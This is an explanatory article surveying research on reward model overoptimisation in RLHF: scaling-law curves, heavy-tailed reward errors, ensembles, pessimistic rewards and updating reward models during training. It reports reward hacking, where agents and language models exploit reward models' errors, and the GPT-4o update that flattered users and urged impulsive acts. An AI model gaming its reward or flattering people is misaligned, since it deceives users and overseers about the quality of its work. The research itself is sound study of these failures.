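In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) observed the same failure in a real model. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger model judged its summaries against ones that people had written. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model's summaries won 25.6% of these comparisons. PPO with a KL penalty raised this to 40.2%, but PPO without the penalty lowered it to 7.2%. Both runs used the same reward model.

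A learned reward can have low error on the comparison data and still be wrong about a policy whose behaviour the data doesn't cover. Theoretical guarantees therefore usually assume coverage, which means that the comparisons include behaviour similar to the policy's.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the score from a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the true reward and called it the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

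They then optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the starting policy depends only on $n$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

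Choosing the best of 1,000 answers, for example, gives a divergence of about 5.9.

With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting policy's gold reward to zero, the researchers fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

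Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant unrelated to the KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ means faster gains, and a larger $\beta$ means that errors in the proxy cancel them sooner. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d$.

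The shapes are visible with illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ for both methods, $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, and $\beta = 0.5$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward, best-of-$n$ | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.23 |

The gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 answers per prompt, and falls to zero by a divergence of 16. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 7.4 and falls to zero at about 55.

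The researchers chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there would be infinite.

One prompt in the paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold reward fell to −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but it doesn't measure any difference between the gold model and what people want.

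### What set the limit

Several results fit the view that the reward model sets the limit. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, whereas repeating comparisons four times made no difference. Changing the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

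The comparison between the two methods is harder to reconcile with the idea that the outcome depends on how far the policy has moved. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve the gold reward and to damage it, so the two methods need different limits on divergence. The divergence also rises when the policy changes in ways that don't affect the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. How much a policy has gained on the proxy is therefore a better guide across algorithms than how far it has moved.

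The gold reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse outside the training data. If longer answers were better in every training comparison, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped being useful. Random noise alone can't cause a fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers that score one point higher on the proxy then raises the gold reward by half a point on average, so stronger selection never lowers the average gold reward.

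Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the balance between quality and divergence but didn't remove overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same rise and fall for a wide range of environments and reward functions, and derives an early stopping rule that provably avoids the fall.

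The decline isn't always gradual enough to anticipate, though. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, including in some of the Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues used.

### Staying close to the reference policy

If distance from the data causes the damage, a KL penalty should reduce that damage. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths with PPO. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving earlier. But at any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward and left the gold reward unchanged. It therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It could prevent the gold reward from falling after its peak but could not raise the peak. The researchers warned that this result may be sensitive to PPO's settings.

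PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows its movement away from the starting policy. They also found that this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did, but they couldn't explain why. If so, overoptimisation depends on the path a policy takes as well as the distance it covers, and the choice of algorithm has some effect.

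Keeping a policy close to its reference can even make reward hacking worse. Developers often train a language model offline with DPO before reinforcement learning, and a stronger constraint at that stage keeps the model nearer to the reference policy. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, in reasoning models, more conservative offline training amplified reward hacking once online training began. The reward combined three reward models, so using an ensemble did not prevent the problem.

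Part of the difficulty is that KL divergence measures changes in the probability of text, whether or not they matter to the reward model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured distance inside the reward model instead. Their reward model is trained to compress each answer into an internal code that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards the rest. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting model's answers in this code, while normal answers stayed among them. They therefore penalised distance in the code, which leaves the policy free to change its wording.

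According to GPT-4, this penalty improved the answers. GPT-4 also decided which answers counted as hacked, so the evidence depends heavily on one judge.

### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that for some kinds of reward error, no KL penalty is strong enough to guarantee a good policy. The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error. Whether a penalty suffices depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline.

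Suppose a policy almost always copies the reference policy but gives answers with an enormous reward error slightly more often. If it raises to 1% the share of answers with an error above 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by about 10 points or more. Raising to 0.001% the share with an error above 1,000,000 has the same effect. The table gives the KL divergence that each change produces.

| Chance of an error above $t$ under the reference policy | Errors above 1,000, raised to 1% | Errors above 1,000,000, raised to 0.001% |
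|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy-tailed) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

If the reward errors have light tails, ten extra points require a divergence of about 10 either way. If they have heavy tails, the required divergence shrinks towards zero as the errors become more extreme. A policy can therefore gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no penalty, while 99.999% of its answers stay the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's warning about measures that become targets.

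They prove a more reassuring result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the answer's quality. If quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. This result requires independence. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers, with a standard deviation of 2. A mediocre answer can reach a score of 6 through an error of three standard deviations, but an accurately scored answer would have to be six standard deviations better than average. Selecting for very high scores then mostly finds mediocre answers, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

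To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. If 1% of answers had used the best text they found, the divergence would have been about 13 and the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03.

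Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore possible, but no existing reward model has been shown to cause it. It would also be hard to reach by ordinary training, because an on-policy algorithm can't reinforce an answer that it never samples, and in the heavy-tailed example an error above 1,000,000 occurs once in $10^{18}$ answers. Rewards from other sources may be more dangerous. Financial returns, for example, are known to be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but a trading agent would then have no reason to avoid huge losses.

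Light-tailed errors alone do not explain the overoptimisation curves, because the gold reward would not have fallen if those errors had been independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments did depend on quality, so that the answers the proxy overrated most were also bad.

### What an ensemble can remove

Both the 2017 system and PEBBLE averaged three reward models, which was meant to cancel some of their errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging works if the reward models are unbiased. The policy's true reward then approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models, so quadrupling the number of models halves the bound on the shortfall.

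Reward models that learn from similar data tend to share mistakes, however. If each of $J$ models has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their mean has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) found that four models reduced error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. At that level, even infinitely many models would leave 56% of a single model's error variance.

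Disagreement between reward models can't reveal errors they share. Suppose three models all give a rambling answer an 8. The answer may deserve the 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all three models overrate length by the same amount. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer, can distinguish them.

Afrin and Shihab also tested an ensemble of five models on grade-school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the ensemble picked one. The 32 answers included a correct one for about 37% of the 120 test problems, but the ensemble picked a correct answer for only 10% when it used the plain average of the five models' scores. On average, the ensemble did 2.8 percentage points better than a single model. More complicated ways of combining the scores reached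 at most 10.8%, which was not significantly better than the plain average. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, earlier experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues had similar results. Ensembles of reward models often reduced overoptimisation, especially when their members already differed before training on preferences, but the policy could still exploit failures that all the members shared.

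### Pessimistic rewards

Instead of averaging, a pessimistic rule lowers an answer's reward when the reward models disagree about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common rules are special cases or approximations of one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the plausible rewards for the answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose three models score one answer 3, 4 and 5, and another 1, 4 and 7. Both average 4, but with $\beta = 1$ the formula gives the first answer 3.69 and the second 2.05. As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean is an approximation to the same formula.

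*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to DPO, using the implicit rewards of several policies. Such rules still depend on the models disagreeing, because if they all give nonsense a 10, the lowest score is also 10.

Xu and colleagues avoid relying on disagreement by training a single reward model against its own favourites. Their method draws up to 128 answers to a prompt, finds the one that the reward model scores highest, and lowers its score relative to the reference policy's answers. At the same time, the reward model must continue to predict the human comparisons, which prevents it from lowering the scores of answers that people demonstrably prefer. The researchers then trained the summarisation model with PPO on the ordinary reward and on the pessimistic one:

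| Reward | With KL penalty: win rate | KL divergence | Without KL penalty: win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

This is the clearest evidence against treating distance from the reference policy as decisive. Moving far from that policy does harm only where the reward model scores outputs too highly. With the pessimistic reward, the policy moved about twelve times as far in KL divergence as the best policy with the ordinary reward, and its summaries were about equally good. Adding the penalty made the result worse because it excluded good policies along with bad ones.

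The practical gain on summaries was small, from 40.2% with the ordinary method to 40.8%. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method scored 98.3, against 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO. The same language model labelled the comparisons and computed this score, so the task had a known true reward. The models were small, and neither task involved collecting new comparisons during training.

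### The sycophancy rollback

A wrong reward signal has also affected a product that hundreds of millions of people use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

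OpenAI traced much of the problem to the reward. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records whether an answer pleased someone at that moment, which isn't the same as whether it helped them.

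According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, automated evaluations before the update's release did not detect the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in trials liked it, and the company released it. The trials and the reward both relied on users' immediate reactions, so the trials could agree with the reward even when it was wrong, as could a second reward model with the same bias.

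The case is evidence that reward errors matter in practice, but OpenAI did not publish how far the model had moved from its predecessor, or whether another algorithm would have behaved differently with the same reward. OpenAI described thumbs-up data as often helpful, so the rollback doesn't show that the signal was useless.

A controlled experiment shows how an extra reward can overwhelm a sound one. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. A short guess always gets the brevity reward, so it earns more on average than a full solution that is correct 90% of the time. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on the sum of the two rewards solved only 22.0% of problems within four attempts. Giving brevity a lower weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight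 that was safe for one size of model failed for another. When the researchers instead rewarded brevity only if the answer was also correct, the model solved 58.1%, and its answers were 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone.

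## Is a changing reward or a wrong reward the greater danger?

Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradients because they expected the reward to change, whereas researchers who study overoptimisation attribute it to errors in the reward. Freezing a good reward model is one way to compare the two dangers. Agents should learn better from the frozen model if change is the greater danger, and worse if errors are, because new comparisons could no longer correct the mistakes that an agent discovers.

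### Three tests with frozen reward models

The 2017 run in which Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training was a rough test of a stable reward. The reward probably changed little after that, yet the agents did poorly. Some Pong agents never learned to score and sometimes played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of moves endlessly. But this reward model was trained only on clumsy play, so it was never a good one. The result shows that stability doesn't make up for an incomplete reward.

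Ibarz and colleagues tested freezing under more favourable conditions. For each of their nine Atari games, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent had a finished reward model from its first step, whereas the original agents had learned while theirs was still improving. After 50 million steps, the new agents were not significantly better than the originals in any game, and they were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the reward model's scores rose while the game score fell sharply, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

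The same thing sometimes happened while the reward model was still learning, especially when the comparisons contained mistakes, but the drops were temporary. Once the overrated behaviour became common, it appeared in the clips for comparison, and the reward model learned to score it lower. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and concluded that training the agent and the reward model together is "not intrinsically problematic".

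*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) investigates why a reward model can train one agent well and fail with the next. The researchers used soft actor-critic on Cheetah, a simulated runner. A first agent learned together with the reward model, and then new agents, starting from random behaviour, trained on the finished reward model. The researchers varied how long the first agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. They did ten runs at each setting and trained five new agents on each run's reward model.

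Longer training improved the first agents but made the new agents worse. After 8 million steps, most of the compared clips showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model therefore learned too little about the transition from bad movement to good. The first agent went through that transition with earlier versions of the reward model, whereas a new agent has to go through it with the final version.

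A second cause appeared in a small grid world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first agents rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model's scores there were almost arbitrary, and some were higher than any score in the inner room. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse. With the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first, because averaging lowered the accidentally high scores. Longer training did not have the same effect in this grid world as before, so that effect may not be general.

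These last two experiments change two things at once, because the new agent has a fixed reward and starts untrained. An agent that continued from the first agent's policy might have done better.

### Where a frozen reward held up

A frozen reward does not always lead to reward hacking. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps, using a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct as the reward. The researchers used an answer key only to check the judge. Over 25,600 answers, the judge's probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for an ordinary version of the same judge. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so on average the judge never overrated the policy's answers.

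The run was short, and the tasks had definite right answers, whereas conversation is harder to judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the reward model's scores kept rising when the policy was trained on them alone, but quality on a separate test first improved and then declined. The policy had learned to repeat certain patterns, such as beginning its replies with "Okay". Quality stayed high when the researchers added penalties that evolved during training, so in this case the changing reward was safer than the fixed one.

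*CoRe* (2026) reports reward hacking in models that generate video. It argues that the main problem is a lack of supervision on the kinds of samples that optimisation leads the generator to produce, rather than general inaccuracy of the reward model. This explanation would also fit the Atari results. As a remedy, *CoRe* continually refits the reward model on the generator's current samples.

### Updating the reward model after every batch

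The largest comparison of fixed and updated reward models comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote two answers and a simulated rater chose one. The rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements. The researchers compared four methods:

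| Method | Answers that the rater compares | Reward model while the policy trains |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | From the starting model only | Fixed |
| Periodic | From a newer policy after every 25,600 choices | Fixed within each round; both networks then start again |
| Online | From the current policy | Changes after every 64 choices |
| Information-directed exploration | From the current policy, in pairs selected to be informative | Changes after every 64 choices |

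The periodic method is an intermediate case. It supplies fresh comparisons, but the reward never changes while a policy is training, because each round starts again from the original model. The online methods use even fresher comparisons, and their reward changes slightly thousands of times during training.

All four methods use a variant of REINFORCE. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y$ and $y'$, the online versions move the policy's parameters in the direction

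$$\Big(p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

Here $p(y \succ y')$ is the reward model's probability that the rater prefers $y$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. The second term, summed over the tokens of the answer, keeps the policy near an anchor $\bar\pi$, whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters. The algorithm applies the rule to each pair in both orders, so if the reward model gives $y$ a 73% chance of being preferred, $y$ receives a signal of 0.23 and $y'$ a signal of −0.23, ignoring $\epsilon$.

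Little in this rule can go out of date, because it has no critic and the reward model learns from each batch of choices before the policy uses its scores. The signal also stays between about -0.5 and 0.5, whatever the scale of the scores. If the difference between two scores doubles from 1 to 2, the signal rises only from 0.23 to 0.38.

All three methods that collected fresh comparisons did much better than the offline one. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. Offline training did worse even though it had a considerable advantage. The researchers kept whichever saved version of the policy had the highest win rate with the simulated rater on separate prompts, so offline training could stop before overoptimisation did much damage. The paper's thousandfold saving at a million choices is extrapolated from fitted curves.

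Updating the reward model accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, since the best method also chooses which pairs of answers the rater compares. It generates sixteen answers to a prompt, which make 120 pairs, and adds 100 small networks to the reward model. The rater sees the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across those networks. In one example, the task was to classify a text's sentiment as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

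### A collapse that one constant prevented

Earlier online algorithms improved at first and then collapsed, which seems to support the view that a changing reward is dangerous. Asghari and colleagues could delay the collapse by lowering the learning rate, or go back to a version of the policy from before it, but both gave worse results than their own method. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge, to each signal. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, for example, signals of 0.23 and −0.23 become 0.24 and −0.22. If the reward model rates two answers equally, the nudge makes both slightly more likely.

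The paper shows that adding a constant to every signal works but does not explain why. If the answers were sampled from the policy's full distribution, the constant would leave the average update unchanged, just as a baseline does. But the algorithm samples each token from only the five most probable ones, so the constant increases the total probability of those five. A likely explanation is that the negative signals had been shifting probability from sensible text to text that the algorithm never sampled, and that the constant counteracts this.

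If that is right, the policy update was at fault, and the changing reward had little to do with it. Running the earlier algorithms on a fixed reward model would have tested this directly, but the paper reports no such run. But the policy stopped collapsing with the nudge, even though the nudge did not slow the changes in the reward.

The simulated rater limits what the experiment can show about people. Its preferences never changed, and its choices exactly followed the Bradley–Terry formula used to train the reward model. It also judged the final policies, so a policy that satisfied a flawed preference would have counted as a success. Within those limits, the result agrees with the Atari experiments. In both, leaving errors in a fixed reward model did more harm than changing the reward to correct them.

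### What a change of reward costs

Updates do have drawbacks, and some of the damage from an early error remains after the error is corrected. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of comparing answers, fitting a reward model and training with PPO. They used small language models, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, and averaged most results over eight runs. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round, but a little remained after the fourth, and most methods improved little after the third.

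The policy's starting point in each round made a large difference. Restarting from the original model was reliable, though it discards whatever the policy had learned correctly. Continuing from the previous round's policy, or from a blend of that policy and the model it had started from, often failed to undo early overoptimisation even though the reward model had improved. This supports the fear behind the 2017 safeguards that a policy could "irreversibly" learn something bad from an early reward model.

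Wolf and colleagues got by far the best results when they fitted each new reward model to all the comparisons so far, rather than to only the latest comparisons or a sample from all rounds. Errors may be most urgent to fix in the policy's newest behaviour, but a reward model fitted without the old comparisons can start to overrate mistakes that raters had already rejected.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that PPO worked better when they switched to a new reward model after every 100,000 answers than after every 50,000 or 25,000. At each switch they reset the critic, because its old estimates no longer applied, and the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients. They suspect that the shorter intervals did worse because a new critic needs time before its advantage estimates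 are accurate.

The DeepMind algorithm, which had no critic to retrain, tolerated a new reward model after every 64 choices. The critic may explain why the two experiments had different results, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

### Refreshing a reward model without new comparisons

New human comparisons are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to get more out of the old ones. When they refit the reward model, they give each comparison the weight

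$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_1$ the policy that wrote them. If the current policy is four times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the other, the comparison counts double. The reward model then concentrates on pairs that resemble the policy's present behaviour.

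The correction matters only if the reward model cannot be right everywhere. With unlimited data and a network that could represent human preferences exactly, the weighted and unweighted fits would be the same. A limited network will make errors somewhere, and the weights move those errors away from the answers the policy now gives. In this analysis, a stale reward model is a special case of a wrong one, whose errors become apparent as the policy changes.

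An 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters and judged the final summaries. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% after three stages, averaged over three runs. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO, it rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run.

It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement, because the method also changes the KL penalty, which at each stage measures distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. In single-run tests with the smaller policy, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, with the policy still trained on the old reward model. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

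The weights also differed very little in practice. Raw weights vary so much that a few comparisons can dominate the fit, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become a million times as likely then counts only 1.4% more than one whose probability has not changed. A further adjustment limits the largest weights. Higher powers, up to 0.03, did not consistently improve results. Reweighting cannot help with behaviour that appears in none of the comparisons.

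Other researchers update the reward model on the policy's new answers but take the labels from the reward model itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called R2M, which treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trains the reward model on that pair. R2M also feeds the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy computes its next word. The updates change only a small part of the reward model, so they take little enough compute to run at every training step. The table shows win rates with GRPO.

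| Reward model during training | Dialogue, 8-billion-parameter Llama (corrected for length) | Summaries, 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Updated on its own labels | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Updated on its own labels, with the policy's hidden states | 35.6% | 81.0% |

RLOO, another policy-gradient method without a critic, showed the same pattern. In dialogue, the reward model's agreement with held-out preferences also rose, from 72.3% when frozen to 78.6% after training with the Llama policy. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the policy did worse than with a frozen reward model, so the states evidently carried useful information.

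The middle row shows the risk of a reward model that learns from its own labels. If it overrates long answers, the answer it scores highest will tend to be long, and training on that choice strengthens the error. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by first discarding answers whose scores are close to the expected score for the prompt, since their labels are the least reliable. A wrong label still passes this filter easily if the answer's score is far from the expected one. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and a policy trained on it won 54.2% of length-corrected dialogue comparisons instead of 51.7%.

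The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this a severe risk of updating the policy and its evaluator together. Without outside evidence, the two can settle on "shared shortcuts rather than the intended objective". The reward would then be up to date but wrong. The DeepMind system had some protection because a separate rater chose between the answers in every batch.

### When the policy shapes its own judge

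Retraining the reward model may not correct its errors, even if the new labels are accurate. The policy generates the answers used for retraining, so it influences its own future scores. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a failure called alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors.

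They model the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. A policy that took this response into account would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle g,\, I(x,y) \big\rangle.$$

The vector $I(x,y)$ describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if the answer $y$ had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector $g$ is the direction of shift that would raise the policy's average score fastest. Their product measures how much retraining on this answer would raise or lower the policy's future scores. Ordinary policy gradients omit this second term.

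The term usually discourages overrated answers, because an accurate label will lower their scores at the next update. But the exact formula could also favour an answer that leads the reward model to overrate other answers. The practical version avoids this by counting only the effect of retraining on the answer's own score. In its simplest form, it adds a multiple of the difference between the reward model's last two scores for the answer. If an answer's score fell from 8 to 5 at the latest update, the reward model had probably overrated it, so the correction subtracts a multiple of that 3-point drop.

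Gauthier and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task where the policy had to find a single peak of true reward in a ten-dimensional space. A small network learned the reward from accurate scores for the 50 most recent samples. The ordinary policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it.

They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, drawing eight answers to each prompt and training on the one with the best score. Another language model replaced the human raters. On 817 questions that test truthfulness, the corrected policy won 63.2% of the untied comparisons. That version of the correction selected answers using the simulated rater's preferences, which ordinary training did not have. A version that used only successive scores won 54.6%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

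The two experiments show that updating a reward model can fail to remove an error. They do not show that updating is worse than freezing, because neither included a frozen reward model. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one often made ordinary training work much better. This suggests that the reward model's errors are the underlying problem and that the feedback loop makes them worse.

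A reward model that is too small can make the policy cycle. Suppose summaries improve up to 100 words and get worse beyond that, but the reward model can learn only that longer is better or that shorter is better. Comparisons of short summaries train it to favour length, so the policy writes longer ones. Once most summaries exceed 100 words, new comparisons train it to favour brevity, and the policy writes shorter ones again. A reward model that can represent an ideal length would end this cycle, but more comparisons of the latest summaries would not.

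## How a reward error enters a policy-gradient update

Two reward errors of the same size can have very different effects on training. The effect depends on how often the policy gives the affected answer and on how that answer scores compared with the policy's other answers.

### Probability times advantage

Suppose a policy chooses among a few possible answers to one prompt and has a separate logit, or raw score, for each. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a policy gradient then changes the logit $z_y$ of an answer $y$ at the rate

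$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's answers. The second factor is the advantage. The first factor appears because the algorithm learns from the answers that the policy gives. Out of 100 sampled answers, one with a probability of 28% appears about 28 times, and one with a probability of 2% about twice.

The table applies this rule to three answers. "Pull" is the probability times the advantage. In the last two columns, the proxy wrongly gives the middling answer a score of 0.

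| Answer | Probability | True reward | Advantage | Pull | Advantage with the error | Pull with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.70 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.112 | −0.02 | −0.014 |
| Middling | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.095 | −0.02 | −0.006 |
| Best | 0.02 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.017 | 0.98 | 0.020 |

Under the true reward, the middling answer's logit grows about six times as fast as the best answer's, although its advantage is less than half as large. When the rule is followed in very small steps, the middling answer's probability rises to about 96% and the best answer's falls below 2%. The best answer recovers only after the average score passes 0.5, when the middling answer's advantage turns negative. It reaches a probability of one half after about 145 units of time, where one unit is the number of steps whose learning rates add up to 1.

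When the middling answer is wrongly scored 0, only the best answer gains probability, and it reaches one half after about 36 units of training time, four times as fast as with the correct score.

### Errors that harm and errors that help

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by how they affect the true reward during training. The familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad answer. For example, if the proxy scored the worst answer 1.2, the average score would be 1.0, and the update would make only the worst answer more likely, even though it is already the most common.

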